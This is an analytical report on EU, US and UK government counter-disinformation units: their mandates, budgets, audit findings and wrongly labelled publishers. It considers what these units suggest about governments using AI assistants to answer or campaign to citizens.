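# What Government Counter-Disinformation Units Teach About Using AI to Message the Public

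## What the units did and how governments now use AI to speak to the public

A counter-disinformation unit is a government office that monitors false or manipulative claims, mostly those spread by foreign states or terrorist groups, and tries to reduce their effect. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom each opened one between 2015 and 2019. The EU has the East StratCom Task Force, which runs the website EUvsDisinfo. The US State Department had the Global Engagement Center. The UK had the Counter Disinformation Unit, which became the National Security Online Information Team in 2023. Critics in Europe and the United States accused such units of policing lawful speech, and the Global Engagement Center no longer exists.

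Governments have since begun to use conversational AI to talk to citizens. The UK government, for example, has tested GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that bases its answers on guidance from the government's website. Developers of such systems have to decide what a state may tell people about claims that its own citizens are free to make, a problem the units faced for a decade.

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive. Misinformation is spread without that intent, as when a worried parent passes on a rumour in good faith. A unit that pursues misinformation is therefore pursuing people who believe what they say. In the 2018 action plan that set the EU's official definition of disinformation, the European Commission excluded honest errors, satire, parody and openly partisan news, and limited the plan's measures to legal content. Police and courts deal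 with illegal content, so a counter-disinformation unit deals mostly with lawful speech.

Intent is also hard to prove. Vériter (2025), in *Countering misinformation in the EU*, called the concept of disinformation flawed because people judge intent and harm by shared social and political understandings, so no neutral observer can determine either from a post. The EU has since moved towards another term, foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), which covers manipulative conduct by foreign actors whether or not the content is false. FIMI therefore includes a foreign network of fake accounts that spreads true stories, but not a citizen's mistaken post.

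### The Global Engagement Center

The American unit grew out of messaging against terrorists. According to *Global Engagement Center*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, the State Department opened a Counterterrorism Communication Center in 2006, replaced it with another office in 2008, and replaced that office in 2010 with the Center for Strategic Counterterrorism Communications. The last of these had about $6 million in fiscal year 2015.

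President Barack Obama abolished it in March 2016 and ordered the creation of the Global Engagement Center through the White House's *Executive Order 13721* (2016). The centre was given the narrow task of coordinating government communications to "foreign audiences abroad" against the Islamic State, al Qaida and other violent extremists, and of building networks of partners outside government who would make their own content and pass on the centre's messages. The order acknowledged the First Amendment, the US constitutional guarantee of free speech, but there was little obvious conflict with it because the centre targeted terrorists and addressed foreigners.

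Congress widened the task nine months later. Section 1287 of the defence authorisation act for 2017 directed the centre to counter propaganda and disinformation from any foreign source, state or non-state, and gave it powers to hire and to make grants. The section was to expire eight years after enactment. *Inspection of the Global Engagement Center* (2022), from the State Department's internal watchdog, the office of inspector general (OIG), reprints the centre's list of functions. These were still focused abroad, and included tracking narratives "abroad" and promoting facts to audiences outside the United States. But the hostile material could be propaganda aimed at the United States itself. When American websites pick up such claims, or arrive at them independently, an office with a foreign mandate ends up judging domestic publishers.

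The centre's budget grew from about $16 million in 2016 to an estimated $32 million in 2017 and $74.26 million in 2020. When the State Department's Office of Inspector General inspected the centre in 2021 and 2022, it had 167 staff, of whom 117 were contractors and only 36 held permanent civil service or foreign service positions. It was also managing 17 active grants and similar awards worth about $47 million. People and organisations outside the government therefore did much of its work.

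Critics mainly attacked the centre's grants. The Congressional Research Service's *Termination of the State Department's Global Engagement Center* (2024) describes lawsuits by several groups alleging that organisations funded by the centre had acted to restrict Americans' lawful posts, sometimes in projects the centre had not paid for. Settlements followed in 2026. In late 2024, supporters in Congress proposed extending the centre to 2031 and requiring the Secretary of State to certify that no grant went to a body engaged in partisan activity or unconstitutional censorship of domestic speech. Congress dropped the proposal. A one-year extension in a stopgap spending bill also failed, and the centre's authority ended on 23 December 2024.

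The State Department moved the centre's remaining staff and work into a new office, R/FIMI, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed in April 2025. Rubio accused the office of spending millions of dollars to silence Americans. According to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*, a Reuters story, he gave no details of how it had done so. Democratic senator Jeanne Shaheen replied that the closure ceded the field to Moscow and Beijing. In The Times of Israel's *Accusing it of targeting Americans, Rubio shutters office that tracks disinfo* (2025), former State Department spokesman Ned Price called Rubio's account misleading and said the office hunted foreign, mainly Russian, operations. Both descriptions can be partly true, since the centre sometimes named American websites and accounts that it believed were amplifying misinformation about the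 war in Ukraine.

### The East StratCom Task Force

The European unit was created without a statute, after the EU's heads of state and government asked in March 2015 for a plan to challenge "Russia's ongoing disinformation campaigns". Russia had annexed Crimea a year earlier. Vériter traced the initiative to the Baltic states, which have large Russian-speaking populations and had been most directly affected by pro-Kremlin propaganda. The initiative needed every member state's agreement, at a time when governments disagreed about Russia and some worried about interfering with free speech.

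The resulting mandate put persuasion ahead of rebuttal. The *Action Plan on Strategic Communication* (2015), from the EU's foreign ministry, the European External Action Service (EEAS), lists promoting EU policies in the countries to the east as its first objective, supporting independent media there as its second, and answering disinformation as its third. The plan calls for "positive and effective messages" built on real success stories, with responses to disinformation "where necessary".

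The East StratCom Task Force was small by American standards. RFE/RL's *EU's Counterpropaganda Effort To 'Get Budget Boost'* put its staff at 14 in November 2017, with around €200,000 from a general communications budget. The EEAS's *Questions and Answers about the East StratCom Task Force* gives a dedicated budget of €1.1 million in 2018, rising to €4 million in 2020, and 16 full-time staff in March 2021. The €11.1 million that the EEAS set aside for 2021 was for the whole division to which the task force belongs.

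The public part of this work is EUvsDisinfo, a searchable database of claims that the team judges to be pro-Kremlin disinformation. It held more than 11,000 entries by spring 2021 and has a weekly newsletter, the Disinformation Review. The EEAS maintains that the team targets messages and not people, that it blacklists nobody, and that the Review is not an official EU position because it rests on selective monitoring. The last disclaimer is odd, because a publisher who finds an article in a database run by the EU's foreign ministry is unlikely to see the listing as a private opinion.

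The task force has outlasted its American counterpart. In May 2025 the EEAS (2025) listed it as one of four regional teams, with the others covering the Western Balkans, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. The EEAS described the task force's work mostly as campaigns, training and support for journalists.

### The Counter Disinformation Unit

The British unit focused more on its own country than the others did. The UK government's *Fact Sheet on the CDU and RRU*, which ministers published in June 2023 after critical press reports, describes its field as content "targeted at UK audiences" that poses a risk to public health, public safety or national security. The culture department set up the unit in 2019. According to testimony to the UK's Covid-19 inquiry cited in Powerbase's wiki entry *Counter Disinformation Unit*, the department had formed a disinformation policy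 team a year earlier, after the Salisbury poisonings, and the new unit brought in the Foreign Office, the Home Office, the Cabinet Office and the intelligence services. It monitored the two national votes of 2019 and grew during the pandemic, when it dealt with claims that bleach cures Covid-19 and that people should burn down 5G masts.

A separate office, the Rapid Response Unit, summarised news coverage for ministers from 2018 to 2022. The government likened it to "a digital cuttings service" and said the unit never contacted social media companies.

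The Counter Disinformation Unit moved to the new science and technology department in February 2023 and was renamed the National Security Online Information Team that October. Narayan (2025), in *National Security Online Information Team*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, attributed the new name to a revised remit. The team now concentrates on threats to public safety and national security, and its description no longer mentions public health. When an MP asked for the team's statutory basis, Narayan described its work and its accountability to ministers and Parliament but named no statute. The government has also declined to publish the team's budget, saying that this would show hostile states the scale of its capabilities, and has told Parliament only that the team's size varies with the threat. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a new National Centre for Information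 Defence. Martin (2026), in *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation*, reported that the centre could absorb work now spread over several departments.

### The five functions

Units like these do up to five different things, and the legal and practical risks differ from one to the next.

Monitoring means collecting and analysing what people publish. The British government says its unit follows themes and never individuals. Big Brother Watch's *Fact checking the Government's 'fact sheet' on the Counter Disinformation Unit* (2023) disputes the government's account, citing the unit's own reports as evidence that it looked well beyond disinformation.

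Labelling means publicly calling a claim, article or outlet disinformation. A label can drive readers and advertisers away from a publisher, even though it doesn't remove any content.

Flagging means telling a platform that a post may break the platform's rules. The British unit flagged content only if it posed a demonstrable risk to public health, safety or national security and officials judged that it breached the platform's terms. The unit also ruled out referring content from journalists, politicians or parties. The minister Feryal Clark stated the government's position in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology Alert Sample*, saying that platforms decide for themselves and that the government cannot compel them to remove legal content. Critics regard these referrals as jawboning, which is informal government pressure on private companies to restrict speech.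 The unit's department also manages the government's relationship with the platforms, so a company has some reason to treat a referral as more than a suggestion.

Funding others means paying researchers, technology firms, media or civic groups to do any of this. This extends a unit's reach but gives it less control over the work.

Units also do counter-messaging, which means publishing the government's own content to rebut or displace hostile claims. Debunking corrects a false claim that people have already encountered, while prebunking warns them beforehand about the claim or the technique behind it. US law gives the state much more room when it speaks in its own name, known as government speech, than when it restricts what others say. This freedom rests on the assumption that the audience knows who is speaking. Official messages that hide their source from the audience are covert propaganda.

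| Function | Global Engagement Center | East StratCom Task Force | Counter Disinformation Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Yes, foreign sources | Yes, mainly pro-Kremlin sources | Yes, content aimed at UK audiences |
| Label | Yes, in public reports | Yes, on EUvsDisinfo | Only through rebuttals |
| Flag | Contact with platforms; extent in dispute | No, by its own account | Yes, under two conditions |
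| Fund others | Yes, on a large scale | Advice on EU media grants | No grants in its official description |
| Send own messages | Yes, to foreign audiences | Yes, mainly to eastern neighbours | Yes, rebuttals and awareness campaigns |

The British unit took on the most sensitive function, flagging content, and its audience was its own citizens, who were the most likely to object. The American unit directed its own messages only at people abroad and got into trouble largely because of what it funded.

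### Answering and campaigning

A government AI assistant is a conversational AI system that a public body uses to speak to people. It is answering when it replies to a citizen's question, whether about a tax deadline or vaccine safety, and campaigning when it starts or steers a conversation to change someone's views or behaviour.

An assistant that only answers questions takes over part of a unit's own messaging. It also labels content, even if nobody planned that. If a citizen pastes in a newspaper article and asks whether it is true, and the assistant replies that it is false, the government has labelled the article in a private exchange that the newspaper will never see. EUvsDisinfo at least publishes its entries, and the EEAS gives an address for corrections. If the operator keeps logs, the assistant also becomes a monitoring tool, and a more intimate one than a search of public posts,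 because people type in questions that they would not post anywhere. Officials still handle flagging and funding.

The operators of an AI system that runs campaigns must also monitor public discussion to decide whom to approach, on what subject and with which argument. To rebut hostile claims, the system must label them. If the operators also connect it to the channels through which platforms receive complaints, it can flag content, and it then does everything the units did except give grants. Hostile actors already do some of this. Martin cites a New York Times report of September 2026 that state-linked groups in Iran and China, and a private Israeli firm, have begun running influence campaigns on largely autonomous AI systems.

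Some conversations shift from answering questions to campaigning. For example, a mother asks how to register her child for school, and the assistant answers, then raises vaccination. Although she started the conversation, the assistant is campaigning once it raises vaccination, because the government chose that subject.

### Sorting the failures, and the evidence for them

How much each of the units' failures should worry a government that wants an AI assistant depends on its cause. Some may come from the task itself, because any office that rules on disputed claims will sometimes rule against someone who was right, or who was wrong but within their rights, and better staff can only make this rarer. Others may come from design. Britain, for example, could have published its unit's budget, as the EEAS did for its own, but chose not to. Either kind may or may not carry over to software. An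 assistant involves no grant recipients to supervise, though it does involve a supplier. However, a wrong label in the material it draws on can recur in every conversation on the subject, with no single publication where someone could notice and correct it.

The evidence comes in several kinds, which prove different things. Auditors have access to an office's staff and records. The State Department OIG spent more than six months on interviews, questionnaires and documents, and could establish whether the centre controlled its contractors and evaluated its programmes. Its stated objectives did not include determining whether the centre's work had suppressed lawful speech. Disclosed emails and files can prove that officials flagged a particular post, but they are a poor guide to how often this happened, because they reach the public through litigants and campaigners who were looking for the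 worst cases.

Court cases test accusations under rules of evidence, but many end before a judge decides who was right. Some end in a consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as an enforceable order without ruling on the merits. Legal rules set out what a government may do, but they don't show what its officials did. Comparing countries can help separate the effects of a unit's task from those of its design, but there are so few units, and the countries differ in so many other ways, that these comparisons can only suggest causes.

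Reach figures count the people who saw a message, not how many believed it. Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect because researchers randomly assign people to see a message or not. They measure the persuasion effect, the change in stated opinion that a message causes, in percentage points against a control group. However, study participants have agreed to pay attention, and most citizens have not. Government AI assistants already in service provide the most direct evidence about accuracy and use, but most of them answer questions, and doing that well is weak evidence about how they would perform in a campaign.

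## What auditors and inspectors found

Official auditors have examined two of the three units in depth, the American and the European. Their findings on how the two offices worked are better supported than most of what critics and defenders have said.

### The inspection of the Global Engagement Center

The inspection and audit branches of the State Department's inspector general both criticised the Global Engagement Center in 2022. Inspections review how an office runs as a whole, and audits test particular programmes against the rules. The inspector general reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary of State.

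The State Department OIG assigned eleven people to the inspection, which ran from August 2021 to March 2022. Because of the pandemic, they worked mostly by video call and met people in person only when classified material required it. They also sat in on meetings and interviewed officials elsewhere in government who dealt with the centre. The public version is incomplete because some findings, including further problems with how the centre produced its reports, are in a classified annex.

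Congress had told the centre to lead and coordinate work across government against foreign propaganda. The inspectors found that it only supported other people's work, and the centre's own senior staff agreed. The Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had each started their own efforts. Some rival agencies had far more money and a competing mandate to coordinate, and the White House's National Security Council had not yet settled who did what. The centre also met resistance inside the State Department, where the bureau for the Middle East refused to approve new programmes that it thought did not fit the bureau's strategy, and blocked one in Syria against Iranian propaganda.

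The centre did fairly well as a supporting office. Most of the officials the inspectors interviewed spoke highly of it, especially its Russia and China teams. But for nearly half its existence it had no presidentially appointed head, so nobody of high rank argued its case with senior officials. The inspectors thought well of the acting coordinator but had concerns about the workplace she had taken over. Staff had filed 26 discrimination and harassment complaints in about twenty months, which the department's civil rights office considered a lot for an office of that size.

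For anyone worried about official labels, the most serious findings concern the centre's dependence on contractors, who made up 70% of its staff. Its Analytics and Research Division, which wrote reports based mostly on social media and other public data, had 43 contractors and no permanent employees. The official who supervised them day to day also oversaw six other divisions. Staff told the inspectors they were uneasy that contractors were deciding to publish reports without a government employee's approval. This is evidence of a missing check, but the inspectors did not name a report that had gone wrong because of it.

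Readers disagreed about the quality of the reports. One regional office praised a study of troll farms in El Salvador. Another agency found a report on the origins of Covid-19 so short of context that it asked the centre for two pages explaining what the data meant. The centre's country teams had requested many of the reports but did not help draft them or see them before publication. The division's leaders replied that their analysts produced data and that outside considerations should not affect it. Their concern was reasonable, since officials who can edit an analysis can also change it to suit policy. During the inspection the centre compromised by letting the country teams, and sometimes other bureaus, comment on drafts.

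The same contractors ran two online platforms on which the centre shared its data and analysis, one for US agencies and one for foreign partners. The centre had never completed the security and privacy assessments the department requires for such systems, so it had no formal analysis of how they handled personal information. The security officers responsible did not know there were two platforms.

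The inspectors also found that the centre could not tell whether it was succeeding. In 2018 Congress had ordered it to measure the outcomes of its activities and adjust its work accordingly. The department's rules require at least one evaluation a year, but the centre did not meet this requirement. Most of the evaluation it did was of counterterrorism work, the subject of only two of its ten strategic objectives. The evaluation coordinators were contractors who could not make decisions themselves and waited a long time for the leadership to make them. The centre's strategy named thirteen risks but gave clear instructions for dealing with only three. Staff complained that it left out the risk to the centre's reputation, which arguably contributed more to the centre's closure two years later than any of the thirteen.

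The 18 recommendations follow from these findings. Five deal with organisation, planning, evaluation and risk; three with grants; three with money, contracts and training; and seven with computer systems and records. None covers how the centre chose whom to name in its reports, or how it corrected a report that named someone wrongly.

The centre accepted all 18 recommendations, and the inspectors marked each one "resolved", which means only that the office has agreed to act. They close a recommendation once they have documents proving that the office did so, and they had closed none when the report was published. The centre began to address several problems during the inspection. For example, it started quarterly reviews of its strategy and cut old, unspent commitments from $3.9 million to $745,000. It promised to finish three of the computing tasks by December 2022.

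### Contractors who spoke for the government

The audit branch had meanwhile been examining the centre's work on Iran, and what it found led it to issue a report before finishing that larger audit. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Internal Controls Are Needed To Safeguard Inherently Governmental Functions* (2022) examined five cooperative agreements, which are grants under which the agency takes an active part in the project, from fiscal years 2018 to 2020.

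The phrase in the title refers to a legal category of functions that federal policy reserves for government employees because they are so closely tied to the public interest. Contractors may advise on these functions and prepare papers, but they may not make decisions that bind the United States. Approving a grant recipient's work is one of the reserved functions, but in four of the five agreements the centre had given that power to a contractor serving as "project officer".

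In two cases the contractor went further and asked grant recipients to produce content on particular themes about Iran, which they did. The grants officer representative, the employee formally responsible for the grants, told the auditors that the messages went against the department's strategic guidance. The representative learned of the request nine weeks after the contractor sent it.

The centre disputed this. It said that the team's director, a government employee, had known of the outreach throughout, that the outreach had followed the guidance in force at the time, and that the guidance the representative cited came later. The auditors' dates partly support the centre, because the conflicting guidance reached the representative twelve days after the contractor's request. But the department's rules give the representative the authority to direct grant recipients, and the representative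 did not know about the outreach. The case is therefore good evidence that the centre had lost track of who was choosing its messages, but weak evidence that it sent the wrong message.

When officials complained that a contractor had overstepped, managers asked a grants officer to investigate. He had neither the means to investigate nor any authority over contractors, so he reached no conclusion, and the managers took this to mean that nobody had broken a rule. The centre told the auditors that its leaders had carried out a thorough, evidence-based review. When the auditors asked for the paperwork, the centre said it could not find any because the results of what it called an informal investigation had been discussed by phone.

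Supervision of the grants had lapsed too. All five projects started before the centre had formally appointed a representative to oversee them, and the appointments took one to sixteen months. After one representative left in July 2020, a project went about a year without a designated successor. The centre relied on automatic emails to tell grant recipients about a change of representative. One recipient admitted that it often overlooked these emails, and another named the contractor when the auditors asked who its government representative was.

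The auditors had reported much the same problem in April 2020. The centre responded by writing a procedures manual, and by August the auditors had closed those earlier recommendations. But the gaps in supervision continued, and the manual itself contained the clause that the later audit faulted, which sent work plans to the project officer for approval. The later audit covered only five agreements on one country, and the auditors did not choose them to represent all the centre's grants, but the manual required the clause in every new award.

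The State Department Office of Inspector General made nine recommendations, and the centre agreed to act on them. It had already changed new agreements so that only government employees approved work plans, and had begun notifying grant recipients of staff changes by letter. It also replaced the title "project officer" and redefined the role. The auditors were still waiting for proof of these changes when they published their report.

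A government that buys an AI assistant can lose control in the same way if an engineer at the supplier edits the instructions that tell the assistant how to discuss Iran or vaccines. The change would take effect in every conversation at once, and the responsible official might again hear of it weeks later, or never.

### The European audit

In *Disinformation affecting the EU* (2021), the European Court of Auditors, the EU's independent external auditor, examined a policy rather than an office. The auditors asked whether the 2018 action plan against disinformation was sound and whether the EU was carrying it out, covering the period up to September 2020. They read documents, met officials, online platforms, fact-checkers and academics, assessed 20 media literacy projects, and surveyed all 27 member states, all of which replied. The EU had spent about €50 million on countering disinformation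 since 2015. The auditors concluded that the plan had been relevant but incomplete, and that it had not delivered all its intended results.

The foreign ministry does its share of this work through its strategic communications task forces, known as StratCom. East StratCom's job is to answer Russia, while the two other task forces of the time, for the Western Balkans and the EU's southern neighbours, began mainly as promoters of EU policy. The auditors objected that leaders had defined the eastern mandate by one hostile country rather than by the need to protect Europe from disinformation from any source. China, for instance, had become a prominent source by the EEAS's own analysis. None of the task forces may deal with disinformation that originates inside the EU. That limit leaves a gap in coverage, but it also keeps the EEAS out of the area where the British unit attracted most of its criticism.

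The task forces' mandates were also vague, resting on political statements by EU leaders without a firm legal basis or stated policy objectives. The 2018 plan called for the EU's foreign policy chief to review the mandates of the two younger task forces, but the review never happened. The EEAS replied that statements by member states' governments in 2019 had already confirmed that all three task forces could challenge disinformation, and that the lack of a single mandate had not held back their work. It conceded that an updated mandate could be useful.

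The plan had promised 50 to 55 extra staff by the end of 2020, but in October of that year the StratCom division had 37 people. Almost all the reinforcements were on contracts limited to six years, and many other staff were on loan from national governments, which sometimes recalled them. The auditors worried that the division would lose expertise. The EEAS answered that it had received 52 new posts over three years, 27 of them for local staff at EU missions abroad, and that fixed-term contracts let it hire specialists. Much of the money came from a temporary budget line that the European Parliament uses to try out new activities.

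The EU had also set up a Rapid Alert System in March 2019 so that governments could warn one another about disinformation campaigns and respond together. Members liked it as a place to share information, but a year and a half later it had issued no alerts, and about a third of the member states accounted for most of the activity. The auditors could not assess its cooperation with online platforms because the StratCom team did not count the cases flagged.

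The auditors accepted that EUvsDisinfo, the task force's public database, had made people more aware of Russian disinformation. They were less sure what it should contain, and wrote that some of its cases posed no threat to EU democracies. They also noted that the Dutch parliament had censured the site in 2018 for wrongly linking a Dutch publication to Russian disinformation. They did not report re-checking a sample of entries, so their work gives no error rate for the database.

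The auditors also doubted that the site could be independent while the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, ran it, and asked whether a civil society organisation should take over. The EEAS replied that EUvsDisinfo was "clearly anchored in the EEAS role and activities". This reply further weakens the EEAS's disclaimer about the site's weekly review. None of the auditors' six recommendations would have transferred the site to another organisation.

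The EEAS accepted every recommendation about the task forces, including regular evaluation of their work and clearer policy objectives. The Commission and the EEAS only partly accepted the call for a dedicated monitoring framework for the whole plan, because they thought a single set of performance indicators would be hard to devise for policy work. In the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on Special Report No 09/2021* (2021), national governments welcomed the report and took note of its recommendations.

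Three years later the European Court of Auditors checked whether the recommendations in its 2021 reports had been carried out. The six bodies other than the Commission, including the EEAS, had carried out 75% of theirs fully or in most respects. The group also includes the European Central Bank and the EU's police and border agencies, so the figure does not show how much of the disinformation advice the EEAS followed. Overall, recommendations on carrying out policies were followed more often than those on designing or evaluating them. This gives some reason to doubt that the EEAS followed the recommendation on evaluation, which the task forces needed most.

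### Britain's missing audit

The British unit appears to have no comparable published audit. The American reports at least made public the kind of staffing and budget figures that the UK government has withheld.

The Intelligence and Security Committee complained that the unit lay outside its remit. The committee, drawn from both houses of Parliament, oversees the intelligence agencies and, unlike ordinary parliamentary committees, has a statutory role in examining secret material. The law and an agreement with the prime minister determine which parts of government it covers. The unit worked with the intelligence services, but neither of the departments that have housed it is an intelligence body. Ministers have pointed instead to the ordinary arrangement, in which they answer to Parliament for the unit.

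Under that arrangement, the committee that covers the department can question its ministers but has no general right to see classified files, while the committee that can see such files does not cover the unit. A minister who says that the team never refers journalists' posts to platforms may well be right, but no outside body has tested the claim against the team's records and published the result. The public has learned about the unit's mistakes largely from campaigners and the documents they obtained.

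An AI assistant could easily fall into the same gap in oversight. Departments that run public services would normally own the assistant, and their usual overseers check cost and delivery, not what a department tells people about disputed claims.

### Outputs and outcomes

Both sets of auditors had trouble judging results because outcomes are harder to measure than outputs. An output is something an office produces, such as a post, report, database entry or grant. An outcome is a change the office wanted to bring about, which for a counter-disinformation unit means a change in what people believe or do. An office can count its outputs from its own files, but to measure an outcome it has to study the audience and show that its work, and not something else, caused the change.

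The US State Department OIG found that the centre had given 34 embassies $8.5 million for local projects over two years. The centre knew where the money had gone, but it had no system for asking the embassies what the projects had achieved, so it could not report any results.

The clearest European example of measuring activity instead of outcomes is EUvsDisinfo. The EEAS could report to the European Court of Auditors that the database held more than 9,700 cases and that visitor and follower numbers were rising. Visitor numbers are closer to an outcome than case counts, but many visitors presumably distrusted the Kremlin already. The Commission's communication department set itself an even weaker target. Only one of the 102 performance indicators in its 2019 plan concerned disinformation, and it counted the meetings of an internal network.

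Counting outputs does some harm of its own because it rewards volume. An entry that wrongly accuses an honest newspaper raises the total as much as a correct one. Staff who must show a growing database have a reason to add doubtful cases and little reason to remove any. A government chatbot would make this worse, since it can hold a million conversations for little money and its operators could present that number as a success.

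The EEAS defended itself by saying that nobody has an established method for measuring the impact of disinformation or of the work against it. This defence has considerable merit. The Commission polls Europeans about their view of the EU, but a rise in approval could come from a stronger economy or from Russia's own conduct, and the auditors accepted that nobody could credit it to EU messages. Nor can researchers give EUvsDisinfo to half of Europe and keep it from the other half. But some of the work can be evaluated. The auditors' criticism concerned the task forces' work beyond their communication campaigns, which implies that the campaigns had received some evaluation, and researchers can test a single message with a randomised experiment.

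Audits do not fill this gap, because auditors compare an office with its rules and stated aims. They could establish that a contractor approved work plans, that the alert system had sent no alerts and that managers had skipped evaluations. When they wrote about effectiveness, they had to rely on other people's opinions. The American inspectors called the Global Engagement Center's August 2020 report on Russia's propaganda network a success because officials and partners had found it useful, and because the centre believed the report had greatly reduced the reach of Russian proxy sites. Neither shows whether any reader changed their mind. A well-run office could pass every audit without persuading anyone, and the centre's poor paperwork does not prove that its messages failed.

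Outcomes would be easier to measure with an AI assistant than with a website, because the assistant's operators could randomly vary its answers and ask people afterwards what they think. The government would then be running experiments on its citizens' beliefs, and an auditor would have to examine those too.

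## Speech that was wrongly flagged or labelled

The auditors did not systematically check whether labels or flags were right, so evidence of mistakes comes from complaints, lawsuits, and official or company documents that outsiders obtained. The best-documented European case concerns three Dutch articles about Ukraine.

### Three Dutch articles

By early 2018 EUvsDisinfo, the East StratCom Task Force's public database, listed articles from three Dutch publishers as disinformation: De Gelderlander, a mainstream regional newspaper; GeenStijl, a sarcastic, right-leaning, anti-EU blog; and The Post Online, a smaller news site in a similar vein. *Crucial EU Initiative that Outs Kremlin Lies Under Fire* (Coynash, 2018) dates the articles to 2015, the task force's first year.

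The database gave a short reason for each entry, and Poynter (2018), an American journalism institute, reported those reasons and the publishers' replies. The entry on GeenStijl summarised its article as claiming that Ukraine was a corrupt, fascist country at the centre of the drug trade and human trafficking, and described this as a repeat of older disinformation with no supporting facts. The publishers replied that the article linked to its sources and that the database had missed its irony. The Post Online had covered other people's opinions, and according to its entry the article seemed "aimed only at worsening the image of Ukraine". De Gelderlander's article on the Buk missile that brought down flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014 reported what a speaker said at a press conference. According to its entry, the article passed on pro-Kremlin disinformation uncritically.

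Peter Burger, who coordinates a fact-checking project at Leiden University, told Poynter that it is everyday journalism to quote a speaker without adding that his claims are false. The complaint about Ukraine's image is harder to defend because it does not identify a false statement. It concerns damage to a country's reputation, in which the EEAS, as a diplomatic service, had an interest.

The entries probably went wrong early, when cases were collected and translated. EUvsDisinfo relied on a network of mostly non-governmental groups to send it cases. European Interest's *EU site against pro-Kremlin 'fake news' questioned* cites a Financial Times report in which people familiar with the site called this a weakness because some groups had their own agendas. Coynash, who defended the site, attributed two of the three entries to translation errors. Hins (2018), in *EU vs Disinfo*, suspected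 that the checkers could not read Dutch and had relied on translation software.

After GeenStijl complained, the EEAS agreed on 2 February 2018 to stop using the phrase "disinforming outlet" and to refer instead to outlets where disinformation had appeared. This withdrew the accusation against the publisher but not the one against the article. The task force also deleted the entries on GeenStijl and The Post Online, but both wanted a public correction, and De Gelderlander's entry was still online. In a writ dated 19 February, the three publishers demanded removal and a correction, with a penalty of €20,000 for every day the EU failed to comply. An Amsterdam court was due to hear the case on 14 March, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch media outlets take EU to court over disinformation claims* (2018).

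Dutch politicians acted before the court did. The government had supported giving the task force more staff the previous November, but the home affairs minister, Kajsa Ollongren, now said on television that the service was on the wrong track and that officials should not take the place of independent journalists. She still thought it had a useful role, according to DutchNews.nl's *Minister under pressure over EU fake news debunkers, MPs call for abolition*. On 6 March the lower house passed a motion, drafted by a governing party and the Socialists, asking the government to seek the abolition of EUvsDisinfo. Only three parties voted against it. On 9 March the cabinet told parliament that it would carry out the motion and look for support in the EU.

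EUvsDisinfo had retracted the labels the day before. It admitted in a notice that it had "wrongly included" all three articles, promised better internal procedures and pointed readers to an online form for reporting mistakes (notice reprinted in full in Schenk, 2018, *EUvsDisinfo Publicly Retracts Disinformation Labels After Lawsuit Threats And Political Pressure*). The publishers dropped their suit, so no court ruled on whether the labels had been unlawful. Hins, a professor of media law at Leiden, doubted that the Amsterdam court could have done so, because the EU has immunity in national courts and such claims belong before its own court in Luxembourg.

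The dispute over De Gelderlander continued after the notice. Coynash wrote that the task force removed the entry after an editor accepted that the headline was misleading and changed it. If so, the original listing was partly justified. DW's *EU counter-disinformation efforts in disarray* (2018) reported that insiders suggested one of the three removals was due more to political pressure than to a mistake. The newspaper's editor-in-chief, however, welcomed the correction of an "error". Even in this well-documented case, the number of errors is therefore two or three, depending on whom one believes.

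### The complaint about procedure and the defence

Alberto Alemanno, a professor of EU law at HEC Paris, and three others complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies, that the site's weekly review violated freedom of expression and the right to due process. Alemanno told DW that outsiders could not tell how the team decided a story was fake, and that accused publishers had no proper right of defence. He also argued that the site fell short of the International Fact-Checking Network's standards, which many fact-checkers follow. He wanted the EU to improve the unit rather than close it.

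The EU replied that a team reviewed every entry and that anyone could report a mistake through the public form. But the form helps only publishers who know they are in the database. The site also carried a warning that a listed outlet might have no link to the Kremlin and might not have meant to mislead anyone, yet the EU still filed such articles as "disinformation cases". The definition of disinformation the EU adopted later that year requires intent to deceive, so some of these articles could not have met it.

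Supporters of the unit thought the criticism was out of proportion. Coynash wrote that three mistakes in three years was hardly a bad record, and the Dutch activist Alice Stollmeyer told DW that any company would be thrilled with an error margin below 1%. The database then held about 3,800 cases, so the three errors made up about 0.08% of them. Seventeen experts, among them Jakub Janda of a Prague think tank, blamed the mistakes on a difficult start with too few people and too little money. Ben Nimmo, a specialist in Russian disinformation, called the database the best available record of how the Russian campaign worked and warned that closing it would be a victory for Moscow.

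Those are good reasons for keeping the unit, but the 0.08% error rate does not support them. It counts only the errors that the EU admitted, all after complaints from publishers in one small country who had lawyers and a sympathetic parliament. The rate also looks low because many of the 3,800 entries came from Russian state media, where a mistake was unlikely. If, say, 100 entries concerned independent European publishers, the three errors would be 3% of the entries that mattered most.

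### What the British files contained

In Britain the evidence comes mainly from Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns for the units' closure. It used freedom-of-information requests for official documents and subject access requests, which let people demand the data an organisation holds about them. Dozens of people in public life sent subject access requests to government departments and shared the results.

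Big Brother Watch's *Inside Whitehall's Ministry of Truth* (2023) lists people whose criticism of the government appeared in the units' files. They included Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, the journalists Peter Hitchens and Julia Hartley-Brewer, and academics from Oxford and University College London. The Conservative MP David Davis appeared in a "vaccine hesitancy" report for arguing that vaccine passports were discriminatory. Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester and now prime minister, appeared in an update on the Delta variant for opposing local lockdowns. The group's campaign page, *Ministry of Truth*, adds that an election disinformation report included the Green MP Caroline Lucas for calling Boris Johnson a liar. The Law Gazette reported that the units had also picked up posts by Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge.

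Some of these cases are more serious than others. Davis and Burnham appeared in papers from the Rapid Response Unit, whose official job was to summarise news coverage, and any press office would note what a prominent MP thinks of a policy. The Counter Disinformation Unit's cases are harder to justify. A contractor working for it included in a "Covid Mis/Disinformation Report" a tweet in which a Big Brother Watch employee shared a petition from the House of Commons website, where parliamentary staff vet petitions. A contractor also passed the unit a post in which Alex de Figueiredo, who researches vaccine confidence, argued that vaccinating all children had risks. Britain's own vaccine advisers had at first declined to recommend vaccinating all teenagers.

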